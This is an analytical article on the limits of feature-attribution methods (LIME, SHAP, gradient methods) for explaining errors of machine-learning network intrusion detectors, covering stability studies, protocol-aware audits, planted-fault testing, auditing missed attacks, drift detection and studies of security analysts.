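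*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) concludes that lists of important features have no tangible practical value for security experts, partly because experts cannot tell from such lists what to do next. The researchers trained decision trees, linear classifiers and a small neural network on traffic from a 5G network and on UDPLag, a denial-of-service dataset in which only 0.6% of flows are benign. On UDPLag, the top features changed with the random seed. They also changed when the researchers trained the neural network with a different batch size, optimiser or split of the data, although standard measures such as accuracy changed by no more than 0.1%.

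This is strong evidence against drawing conclusions about attacks in general from one detector's attributions, but weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong. In UDPLag, 30 of the 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, so two training runs could produce detectors that rely on different features and perform equally well. Correct attributions for these detectors should differ. An analyst investigating one detector's errors needs an attribution that is right about that detector, even if it does not apply to the next version.

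Consistency also doesn't show that a detector has learned something sensible, because a consistent explanation can point to a shortcut. On the 5G data, Subasi and colleagues found that the same two features ranked highest for the decision trees with every method and seed they tried. One was sTtl, apparently the sender's time-to-live value, which is the same field that let nPrintML identify the attackers' machines.

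Subasi and colleagues also introduced cross-explanations. They took the three features that one method ranked highest for one model and trained a separate decision tree on only those three. The features counted as transferable if the new tree reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95. This coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct attack and benign verdicts, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing. Only one of five sets was transferable on the 5G data and four of eleven on UDPLag.

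The choice of this coefficient matters when benign flows are rare. A neural network trained on the three features that SHAP ranked highest on UDPLag was 99.8% accurate, but its coefficient was only 0.87 and it flagged 131 of 635 benign flows as attacks.

Lukas and Garcia also retrained detectors after removing the features that each method ranked lowest. With SHAP's ranking, the F1 of their neural network rose by 17.5%, but that of their support vector machine fell by 21.0%, compared with 5.2% for a random ranking. Retraining can test whether the remaining features are enough for a new model, but it cannot identify which features the original detector used, because that detector may depend heavily on a feature that a new model can easily do without.

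### Flows that cannot exist

Replacing features one at a time can create impossible flows. If a flow's longest packet is 500 bytes and its average packet is 480, and LIME changes only the maximum to 200, the average exceeds the maximum. SHAP can mix a UDP flow with a TCP flow and produce a UDP flow with TCP flags, which UDP does not have.

The detector returns a score for such a flow, but training did not ensure that the score is meaningful. A tree ensemble might have learned to classify flows with many connection-opening flags as attacks without checking the protocol, because every training flow with such flags used TCP. Adding these flags to a missed UDP attack would then raise the score, and the attribution would suggest that the attack looked benign because it lacked them, even though no UDP attack could have had them.

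El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, define a rule-valid set, which contains every combination of feature values that satisfies a declared list of rules. They use four kinds of rule:

- Each value must be possible by itself. A duration cannot be negative, for example.
- Related statistics must be in the right order, such as a maximum packet length at least as large as the mean and a mean at least as large as the minimum.
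- Features that belong to one protocol must be zero in flows that use another.
- Calculated features must match their sources, so the range of packet lengths must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

Their main theorem concerns two detectors that give the same response to every rule-valid flow. If an explanation method queries only rule-valid flows and makes the same random choices in both runs, it must return the same explanation for both detectors. The proof is that the first query is the same for both detectors, so they give the same response, which leads to the same second query, and so on until the method stops. If the method makes even one query outside the rule-valid set and the response affects the result, the two detectors can receive different explanations.

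If a method sometimes leaves the set by chance, the probability of getting different explanations is at most the probability that a run leaves the set. If two detectors have different probabilities of this happening, the smaller probability is the upper limit.

The theorem is harder to apply to gradient methods because "response" means whatever the method reads from the model. Suppose v is a TCP flag count that is always zero in UDP flows. For UDP flows, one detector always returns 0 and another returns v. Both score every possible UDP flow 0, but the gradient with respect to v is 0 for the first detector and 1 for the second. A gradient method can give them different attributions even when it is applied only to possible flows.

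The theorem rules out one source of error but does not guarantee a correct explanation, because a method that gave the same ranking for every detector would also satisfy it.

### What the protocol-aware audit found

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of four attribution methods. PA-LIME picks a protocol at random, draws the discrete features from training flows with that protocol and adds random noise to the continuous features. It then repairs the result, for example by setting TCP flags to zero in a UDP flow. PA-SHAP fills in unknown features from benign flows. Its Kernel SHAP form repairs the resulting mixtures, but its forms for tree ensembles and neural networks do not. PA-IG and PA-DeepLIFT replace the all-zero baseline with a training flow whose score is close to the decision threshold.

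These choices can distort error analysis. A benign baseline tends to hide the features that make an attack look benign, so PA-SHAP is a questionable choice for missed attacks even if all the flows it generates are possible. Repairs can also change several features at once. If PA-SHAP lowers the maximum packet length and the repair then lowers the average, the contribution assigned to the maximum includes part of the average's effect.

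The audit covered NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger successor to CIC-IDS2017. On each dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard and protocol-aware explanations for a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. To measure LIME's repeatability, they explained the same input several times and compared the resulting lists of top features. The score for two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Each cell shows standard LIME first and PA-LIME second.

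| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17, 0.52 | 0.23, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.37, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.69 | 1.00, 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00, 0.39 | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.60 |

In the six settings where standard LIME had a perfect repeatability score of 1.00, PA-LIME averaged 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this difference because an analyst might have trusted an explanation with a perfect score. But in the other six settings, PA-LIME was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against standard LIME's 0.31. PA-LIME's repeatability was thus moderate on all four datasets, while standard LIME's was either perfect or poor. The researchers do not establish why, and they do not report their random seeds, so some of the perfect scores may have come from repeating the same random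 choices.

They also measured faithfulness, which they define as the correlation between the size of features' contributions and the fall in the score when the top-ranked features are set to their averages. The sign of this correlation differed between standard LIME and PA-LIME in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the neural network's correlation went from 0.49 to −0.30, which would mean that features with larger contributions tended to matter less.

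PA-LIME scored worse than standard LIME in the faithfulness test for the neural networks, where the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, but better for the random forests, where it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The test replaces features with their averages, which can produce impossible flows. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that such a test has the same weakness as an explanation that leaves the rule-valid set, but did not repair or check the flows in their own test. A low correlation could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the test relied on meaningless scores.

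The audit's largest gap is that it never measured how often the standard methods create impossible flows, which would require logging every query. Without this measurement, nobody can tell how much of the difference between standard and protocol-aware explanations comes from impossible flows. PA-LIME also both changes the sampling and adds repairs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Testing a version with the new sampling but no repairs would help.

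Other researchers could not repeat the experiments exactly, because the paper does not give the data splits, the full list of rules for each dataset, the settings of the explanation methods or the results of individual runs. The rules are also only a minimum. A flow with a single packet and a duration of ten minutes would satisfy all the example rules above, even though such a flow is impossible. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between flows that satisfy the rules, flows that resemble real data and flows that could be reconstructed as actual packets, but they tested only whether flows satisfy the rules.

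### Disagreement and cost

In the same audit, different combinations of detector and explanation method often produced different feature rankings. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of combinations on each dataset. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The top five features overlapped by between 17% and 32% on average.

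Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since many pairs involved different detectors. But on NSL-KDD, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 for the same neural network. Warnecke and colleagues had found that their six methods all selected different top features for the network that detects vulnerabilities in code.

Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things. Subasi and colleagues give the example of a model whose score is 0.1 times a number describing recent attack history, plus 0.9 if the traffic density exceeds 7. Traffic density has the larger possible effect because it can change the score by 0.9. But its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a gradient method ranks attack history first. An analyst investigating why the detector missed an attack usually wants to know the effect of a realistic change, which a gradient at one point does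 not provide.

Two attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. PA-IG and PA-DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.97 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but they explained the same neural network and chose their baselines by the same rule, so they could share an error caused by an unsuitable baseline. Two methods that use different baselines and query the model differently would provide more independent evidence.

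Comparing an attribution with expert knowledge can also mislead. El-Mahmoud and colleagues listed six to eight relevant features for each type of attack and measured what share of them appeared among the attribution's top 15. Their best reported result for password guessing over SSH was 63%, from PA-SHAP on a random forest. But if a detector relies on a shortcut, a correct attribution should rank the shortcut highest and score poorly on this test. An attribution that matches an expert's expectations could miss the fault the analyst is looking for.

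The protocol-aware methods also take longer. The table shows the average time per explanation in milliseconds.

| Detector and method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| Neural network, LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 54.6 |
| Neural network, DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 13.9 | 248.5 |
| Random forest, LIME | 127.3 | 1,738.0 |
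| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.1 | 1,990.7 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 123.4 | 1,737.4 |

The paper does not name the hardware, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for planning. At these speeds, PA-LIME would explain 200 missed attacks in about six minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation. Explaining the 10,000 daily false alarms from the earlier example would take almost five hours, whereas standard SHAP on XGBoost would take about a second.

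### Different detectors with the same attribution

Even a stable attribution that uses only possible flows may not show how the detector behaves. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) for the point that complete and linear attributions need not recover a model's behaviour. An attribution is complete in this sense if its contributions add up to the difference between the flow's score and the baseline's. Warnecke and colleagues' completeness criterion is unrelated. Attributions are linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attribution is the sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

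Suppose a detector misses a password-guessing session with 2 guesses per minute, giving it a score of 0.20. The baseline is an otherwise identical session with 10 guesses per minute, which the detector catches with a score of 0.80. The attribution must then assign the whole difference, −0.60, to the guess rate.

We can add to this detector a function h that depends only on the connection rate and is zero at 2 and at 10 guesses per minute. Because h is zero at both rates, its contributions must add up to zero. SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign zero to the features that h ignores, so the connection rate's contribution must also be zero. By linearity, the new detector has the same attribution as the old one, whatever values h takes at other rates.

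The two detectors can behave differently at those rates. If the first detector's score rises steadily with the rate, it is 0.35 for a session with 4 guesses per minute. If h is −0.25 at this rate, the second detector's score for the session is 0.10. A slightly faster attack would therefore be easier for the first detector to catch and harder for the second, although the attribution is −0.60 for both. Limiting the queries to rule-valid flows does not solve this problem, because 4 guesses per minute is possible.

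The argument applies only to detectors flexible enough for their scores to rise and fall between two inputs, which includes neural networks and tree ensembles but not linear classifiers. It shows that an attribution can fail in this way, not that this happens often with trained detectors. Comparing the flow with several baselines rules out more of the functions that cause this failure, but not all of them.

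The most practical solution is to query the detector directly. An analyst who wants to know whether it would have caught a faster attack can have it score a session with 4 guesses per minute. The attribution is still useful because it suggests which of the 82 features to vary. Subasi and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on counterfactual explanations, which identify changes that would produce a different verdict, and on prototypes, which are typical examples an analyst can compare with a flow. A counterfactual can be checked with one query, but like Marino and colleagues' corrections, the change it identifies may only exploit an irregularity in the model.

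### Planting a known blind spot

Attributions can reveal cues that nobody was looking for. Warnecke and colleagues found suspicious features in all four of their security models. The PDF detector used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, and one of the Android detectors treated a combination of touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission as a sign of a benign app. In his dissertation, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Warnecke added an algorithm that selects meaningful explanations for inspection and concluded that many existing models do not necessarily solve the problem their developers trained them for.

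These discoveries do not show how many cues the researchers overlooked. They recognised the letter-sized boxes as irrelevant because the feature was clearly named and obviously unrelated to malware. They found the source-code model's explanations, which highlighted features such as brackets and semicolons, much harder to interpret. Researchers could easily miss a cue that looks plausible or that no single feature describes.

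The most direct way to test whether an attribution can be trusted is to plant a fault in the intrusion detector and see whether the analyst finds it.

1. Choose a harmless property that real flows can have, such as a particular initial TCP window size. Label all attacks with this property as benign in the training data.
2. Train several detectors on the altered data and several on the original data.
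3. Check that the first group of detectors misses new attacks with this window size, and that changing only the window size makes them detect the attacks again. Otherwise, the detectors have not learned the planted fault, and the window size is not the correct answer.
4. Explain errors from all the detectors and give the explanations to analysts who do not know what the researchers planted, or which detectors have the fault.
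5. Count how often the analysts identify the window size in the detectors with the fault, and how often they report causes that do not survive the check in step 3.

The detectors trained on the original data are necessary because a method that always ranked the window size first would find every planted fault. A random ranking of 82 features would put the window size in the top five about 6% of the time, so a useful method has to beat that rate. A detector may instead rely on another feature that identifies the same flows, such as a time-to-live value that only one attacking machine uses. In that case, the researchers should count any feature as correct if changing it restores detection.

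Some of the planted faults should not be traceable to any feature the model uses. For example, the researchers could remove the count of different ports from a port-scan detector. SHAP would still divide the score among the remaining features, because its contributions must add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. An analyst who confidently named one of those features as the cause would be wrong, because the missing count caused the error.

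*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a preliminary check that takes less work, which tests whether explanations depend on the model and the training labels. An attribution that barely changes when the detector's weights are randomized cannot explain what the detector learned. The check serves much the same purpose as comparing a probe's results with those from an untrained network.

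None of the four evaluations described above used a planted blind spot. Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in image classifiers, but to test methods for finding groups of errors rather than to test attributions. Zaro created known blind spots in intrusion detectors by withholding attack families. These blind spots would be useful for testing whether an analyst recognises a systematic failure, but they do not provide a correct ranking of features, because nobody knows in advance which features the detector will rely on when it misses an unfamiliar attack.

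El-Mahmoud and colleagues came closest with a test on flows that an adversarial attack had altered to fool their neural network. They measured how often the top-ranked feature was one the attack had changed: 6.4% for LIME, 15.2% for PA-LIME, 0% for SHAP and 3.8% for PA-SHAP. For the top three features, the overlap with the changed features was 38.4% for PA-LIME and 20.0% for LIME.

These figures are low but hard to interpret. The main attack in the audit, the fast gradient sign method, normally changes almost every feature by the same amount, and the paper does not explain which features it counted as changed. The altered features also may not be the ones that caused the misclassification. The researchers did not measure false discoveries either, for example by explaining flows the attack had not altered.

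A planted-fault test would be practical for many detectors, since tree ensembles and small neural networks train quickly. Its result would apply mainly to the kind of fault the researchers planted. The methods that Plumb and colleagues tested, for example, did much worse on photographs than on simple synthetic images. The test should therefore include several kinds of fault, some involving combinations of features, and use traffic from the network where the detector will run.

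## Limits on detectors in service

In a laboratory, researchers know which flows are attacks, so they can list and explain every error. A company that runs a detector sees only some of its errors. A false alarm reaches an analyst, who may ask why the detector raised it. A missed intrusion raises no alert, so nobody asks for an explanation, although Neupane and colleagues say the first step in debugging a model is understanding why it misclassified something.

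### What the alert queue hides

Suppose the detector from the earlier example is in service and receives the same 10,000 attack flows. It misses 120 of the 400 slow password-guessing flows and 80 of the other 9,600 attacks. The analysts receive 9,800 alerts about real attacks, of which 280 (2.9%) concern slow password guessing. The true share is 4%, but the analysts have no other figure to compare theirs with. If the detector missed all 400, the analysts would receive no alerts about slow password guessing, and the company might conclude that nobody was attempting it.

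Reviewing alerts shows an analyst what share of them are real, but not what share of attacks the detector catches. The alerts also don't include the missed attacks needed to compare attributions. False alarms are easier to study because nearly every unflagged flow is benign. For example, the analyst can divide the number of false alarms from backup software by the total number of flows it produced, then compare that rate with the rate for other traffic.

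Retraining on the analysts' verdicts can make a blind spot worse, because all the new labels come from flows that scored above the alert threshold. If the analysts mark several hundred alerts as benign, the new model will give similar flows lower scores. Attacks that resemble them may then fall below the threshold, where nobody corrects the mistake.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners whose results are consistent with this difference in visibility. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Perhaps practitioners seldom find out about missed attacks, though the survey did not collect reasons for the answers.

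### Auditing unflagged traffic

The most direct remedy is to draw unflagged flows at random and have someone inspect them. If one in 100,000 is an attack, the probability that an audit of n flows includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

An audit of 10,000 flows has a 10% chance of including a missed attack. A 50% chance takes about 69,000 flows, and a 95% chance about 300,000. At a minute per flow, auditing 300,000 flows takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. The number of flows needed depends only on how rare the missed attacks are, not on the size of the company.

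The 300,000 flows would contain three attacks on average, too few to show whether the misses share a cause. If the auditors wrongly judge one benign flow in 1,000 to be an attack, they will report about 300 false discoveries along with the three real ones. If they recognise every attack they see and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one unflagged flow in 100,000 is an attack. The flows have to come from a long period, since a single afternoon may contain no attack sessions.

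Auditing the flows with the highest scores below the threshold takes much less work. If half of the missed attacks are among the top 1% of unflagged flows, one in 2,000 of those flows is an attack, and a sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This would work well for attacks like Zaro's unseen port scans, most of which scored above ordinary traffic but below the threshold. It would not find attacks that score far below the threshold, so part of the audit should remain random. To estimate the overall miss rate from this mixed sample, the analyst has to weight each attack found by the inverse of its chance of selection.

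A specific suspicion also narrows the search. If all the missed attacks target login servers that receive 1% of the unflagged traffic, auditing 3,000 login flows is enough for the same 95% chance. Such a suspicion can come from an attribution for a single known miss.

### Replays, incident reviews and second detectors

A company can run known attack programs against its own test machines, instead of waiting for attacks, and count how many sessions the detector catches. These sessions have reliable labels and can go through the sensors in service. If the detector catches all of 50 independent sessions, its miss rate on that attack could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. This test doesn't measure how well the detector catches attacks that nobody thought to include.

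Incident reviews work backwards from known damage to the traffic. They can reveal attacks that the company did not anticipate, but they tend to miss those that caused no visible harm, and they may come months after the attack. A review should also check whether the detector really missed the attack. Alahmadi and colleagues report that a malware detector did raise an alarm during the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. One of the company's operations centres escalated the alarm, but another ignored it. An analyst who counted this as a missed intrusion would look for a fault in the detector rather than in the response to its alarm.

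A second detector can expose attacks the first one missed when it raises an alert and the first does not. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, who said they would drop a tool for raising too many false alarms but not for missing attacks. Some already ran several tools to cover the misses.

The overlap between two detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose analysts confirm 90 attacks from detector A's alerts and 60 from detector B's, with 50 in both groups. A caught 50 of B's 60 attacks, or 83%. If it caught the same share of all attacks, there were about 90/0.83, or 108, attacks in total. Together the detectors found 100, so about eight went undetected.

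The estimate assumes that the two detectors miss attacks independently. If both are weak on slow password guessing, they will miss the same sessions and the estimate will be too low.

### Working with limited access

Companies often buy their detectors, and the vendor may reveal little about how they work. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that an alert often comes with a one-sentence description, while the logic behind it is proprietary. Mink and colleagues interviewed a manager who worried that explanations could expose intellectual property to customers and wanted to be able to redact them.

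| What the analyst has | What still works | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alerts from a closed product | Error rates by group, replayed attacks, a surrogate fitted to past alerts | Attribution of scores, probes |
| A score for any flow the analyst submits | The above, plus LIME, Kernel SHAP and searches for a correction by trial and error | Gradient methods, exact SHAP for trees, probes |
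| The model itself, but no recorded activations | Every method suited to that type of model, if the analyst kept the inputs and can rerun them | Explaining flows whose inputs are gone |

Many closed products accept packets rather than rows of features, so an analyst who wants to test whether a lower connection rate would change the verdict has to generate traffic at that rate. This is slow, but it avoids the impossible flows that LIME and SHAP can create. The analyst can also build a surrogate by calculating flow features independently and fitting a tree to the record of flagged and unflagged flows. If the vendor's detector uses other features, however, the tree can only describe which traffic triggers alerts, not how the product classifies it.

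Access to the model is not enough if the features in service differ from those in the laboratory. Vela and Pellicer's system, for example, missed a password-guessing alert because most fields were absent in service. When features differ, attributions from the laboratory may not apply to the deployed detector, and a probe fitted to laboratory activations may fail. Error rates by group remain valid if the analyst measures them on traffic from the deployed system. The analyst can check for differences by running one packet capture through both the laboratory and deployed feature programs and comparing the resulting rows.

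Privacy mostly restricts who can check an analysis. Vela and Pellicer point out that traffic from a real investigation belongs to the affected organisation, contains personal and business data, and includes at most a few thousand events from one incident, so they train their model on other data. Every method in the table can run inside the organisation, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The organisation may be able to publish error counts for each group, but individual explanations are riskier to publish because they usually show the flow's feature values.

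Even the people monitoring a network may lack access to details about it. Five of the seven operations centres that Alahmadi and colleagues visited monitored networks for other organisations. One engineer said that analysts may never see a customer's network diagrams because the diagrams are classified, and without a diagram it is hard to tell whether a connection between two machines is normal.

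### The cost of explaining every flow

A busy network might produce 10,000 flows a second. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured about 1.7 seconds per explanation for protocol-aware LIME, so explaining every flow would require about 17,000 parallel workers. Their protocol-aware DeepLIFT would need 67 workers on a neural network, and standard SHAP on XGBoost would need about one. Computing time therefore rules out explaining every flow with slow methods that query the model repeatedly, but not with some faster methods.

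The fastest methods can produce far more explanations than people have time to read. Ten thousand flows a second is 864 million a day, and nobody could read that many explanations. It makes more sense to explain only the alerts and a sample of the other flows. Nearly half of the practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, which one worker running protocol-aware LIME could easily explain. Explaining one in 10,000 unflagged flows would take two more workers and show what explanations of ordinary benign verdicts look like.

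If one unflagged flow in 100,000 is an attack, this sample would include about one missed attack a day, and nobody would know which flow it was. The company should therefore keep the feature rows so that it can explain a miss discovered later. At four bytes per number, 82 features for 864 million flows need about 283 gigabytes a day before compression. It must also keep the version of the model that made the decision. Vela and Pellicer record a cryptographic hash of each model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so an investigator can verify that the model being explained is the one that classified the evidence.

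### Traffic that changes

Traffic changes as companies install software and attackers alter their methods. This change, called concept drift, can make an explanation outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose a detector's score rises by 0.01 for every megabyte sent, and the baseline flows average 10 megabytes. A 30-megabyte flow gets a SHAP contribution of +0.20 for its size. If the company then moves its backups to the network and the average rises to 30 megabytes, the same flow gets a contribution of zero under an updated baseline. Attributions from different months would be comparable if the company kept the old baseline, but the old baseline may no longer represent normal traffic.

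Error groups become outdated too. Retraining may fix a blind spot or create another, and a group defined by a software version disappears when the company upgrades. One manager told Mink and colleagues that a detection rule lasts 30 to 90 days and a machine-learning model about three to six months. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests analysts should retest known error groups at least every few months and after each retraining.

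*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that looks for individual flows unlike anything in the training data and explains what makes them different. It runs alongside the classifier and does not depend on its verdicts, so it gives analysts a reason to look at some flows that raised no alert.

CADE first trains an autoencoder to compress each flow into a short vector. Besides penalising reconstruction errors, the training adds a penalty for each pair of flows,

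(1 − y)d² + y × max(0, m − d)²,

where d is the distance between their compressed vectors, and y is 0 for two flows of the same class and 1 for flows of different classes. The first term pulls flows of one class together. The second pushes different classes apart until they are at least m from each other.

The system then calculates each class's centre and the median distance of its training flows from that centre. A new flow at distance d from the centre has a drift score of |d − median| / MAD, where MAD is a scaled median of the training distances' absolute deviations from their median. If a class has a median of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a flow at distance 2.0 scores 5. CADE treats a flow as drifting if it scores above 3.5 for every class, and it ranks drifting flows by their distance from the nearest centre so that analysts can start with the most distant.

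To explain a drifting flow, CADE takes the training flow closest to the centre of the nearest class. It then searches for a small set of features whose values, when copied from that training flow into the drifting one, bring its compressed vector as close to the centre as possible. Yang and colleagues chose this over searching for a change that would make the flow count as normal, because drifting flows can be so far from the known classes that small changes never cross the boundary. The search would then have nothing to guide it.

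CADE was tested on flows from a 2018 intrusion dataset, with one of three attack types withheld from training each time. On average, 98% of the flows an analyst inspected belonged to the withheld type, and the analyst found 93% of all such flows. The F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.65 for Transcend, an earlier drift detector.

The withheld attacks were far more common in these tests than new attacks would be in service. For example, if all 9,238 infiltration flows in the dataset went into the test set along with a fifth of the other flows, they made up 28% of it. Applying the average results to that mixture gives a false-flag rate of about 0.7%, or about 7,000 false flags per million ordinary flows. The ranking would help only if new attacks were stranger than most of those falsely flagged flows.

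To test CADE's explanations, Yang and colleagues copied the features it selected into the infiltration flows. The average distance to the nearest centre fell from 11.7 to 2.3, compared with 6.2 for the best alternative method and almost no change for randomly chosen features. CADE's results varied widely between flows, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The test shows only which features made a flow unusual, and these may not be the features that led the classifier to misclassify it.

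*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) similarly criticises CADE because its autoencoder is independent of the classifier. The autoencoder can therefore neglect the patterns the classifier relies on and detect poorly the drift that matters to that model. The paper also objects to drift detectors that consult the training data during operation, because storing large datasets at every site creates security problems. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) also applies explanation methods to drift in malware classification. Results on malware may not carry over to network traffic, where benign behaviour also changes constantly.

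Yang and colleagues focused on entirely new classes, but slow password guessing is a variation of a known one. If its flows look like ordinary logins, CADE would probably not flag them as unusual. Drift detection is therefore most useful for attacks that resemble neither known attacks nor benign traffic.

### What analysts say and do

After their survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in the seven operations centres. One lead analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. The researchers concluded that most false positives were "benign triggers", in which a tool correctly recognises a pattern that has a legitimate cause. They based this on the interviews rather than a count of alarms. Benign triggers may help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study, which the researchers cite, did not consider false positives a significant problem.

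An authorised vulnerability scan is a typical benign trigger. An alert about it is a false alarm, but its flows may be identical to those of a hostile scan. An attribution would correctly identify the number of ports contacted as the reason for the alert, but this would not help the analyst, who needs to know whether the company ordered the scan. Other false alarms come from a badly chosen pattern. One centre had a customer that sold a "drop table", and each sale triggered a database-attack alarm because "drop table" is also a database command. An explanation that highlighted the matching words would have revealed the fault immediately.

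Mink and colleagues asked their 18 participants about four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, similar past examples, the model's confidence, and the history of the suspicious file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each would be helpful. These opinions were largely about tools they had not used, since only three had encountered highlighted features in their work. Ten wanted explanations to check the model, and nine wanted them to understand the attack.

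Some participants worried about the extra work and misleading explanations. An engineer feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Participants did not always find hand-written rules easy to understand either. One manager described having to track down the person who wrote a rule to find out what its alert meant.

In a more recent study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested what analysts do rather than asking for their opinions. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European operations centre six cases from the analysts' own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why in their own words. They could use their normal tools, but not AI.

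The 12 analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases but gave a correct explanation in only 22 of those 60. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, using a database that listed the scanning machine's role. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about software developers' traffic, but only one could say what had caused it. Three analysts dismissed a real connection to an attacker's control server. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was available in the logs or the database.

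The exact figures are uncertain. The case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations, not 22. The results list one case of Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but a footnote seems to describe it as a real one. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls to 54. The centre used rule-based alarms, and the time limit may have led analysts to write less than they knew.

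Still, the study suggests that an analyst's verdict of "false alarm" may be good enough for counting errors, but the reason the analyst gives is weak evidence of the cause. Neither experience nor confidence reliably indicated which analysts would explain a case well. The best three analysts compared several fields and looked for related events, so an explanation tool might help more by showing those fields and events together than by adding another list of numbers.

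### Explanations and attackers

Attackers can manipulate explanations and learn from them. Only four of the participants in Mink and colleagues' study named resistance to attacks as an important factor in choosing a detector. A company should restrict access to detailed explanations as carefully as access to the model, give customers a redacted version where necessary, and log who requests them. It should also never let software close an alert solely because the explanation looks harmless. Before dismissing a serious alert, an analyst should check the explanation against evidence from outside the detector, such as the packets or the machine's logs.

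### From an unusual flow to its meaning

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described a semantic gap in anomaly detection. A detector reports that some activity is unusual, but an operator needs to know what it means and whether to act. A sudden increase in connections could be an attack, a new backup program or a fault.

Some of this gap has closed. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can identify the likely type of attack, and the later methods LIME and SHAP can show which features affected the score. The operator may now learn that the detector flagged a possible port scan because one machine contacted 200 ports. But the flow data doesn't include whether that machine is the company's own scanner, so attribution can't reveal it. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend adding such context to alarms, including the customer's working hours. Moosmann and colleagues'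 vulnerability scan case, which had by far the most correct explanations, shows how much this context can help.

Little evidence shows whether attributions help operators with the rest. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found a study in which ten analysts from operations centres judged the quality of software-generated explanations. An analyst can approve of an explanation and still misunderstand the alert, so a better test would repeat the six-case exercise, giving some analysts attributions and others information about the machines.
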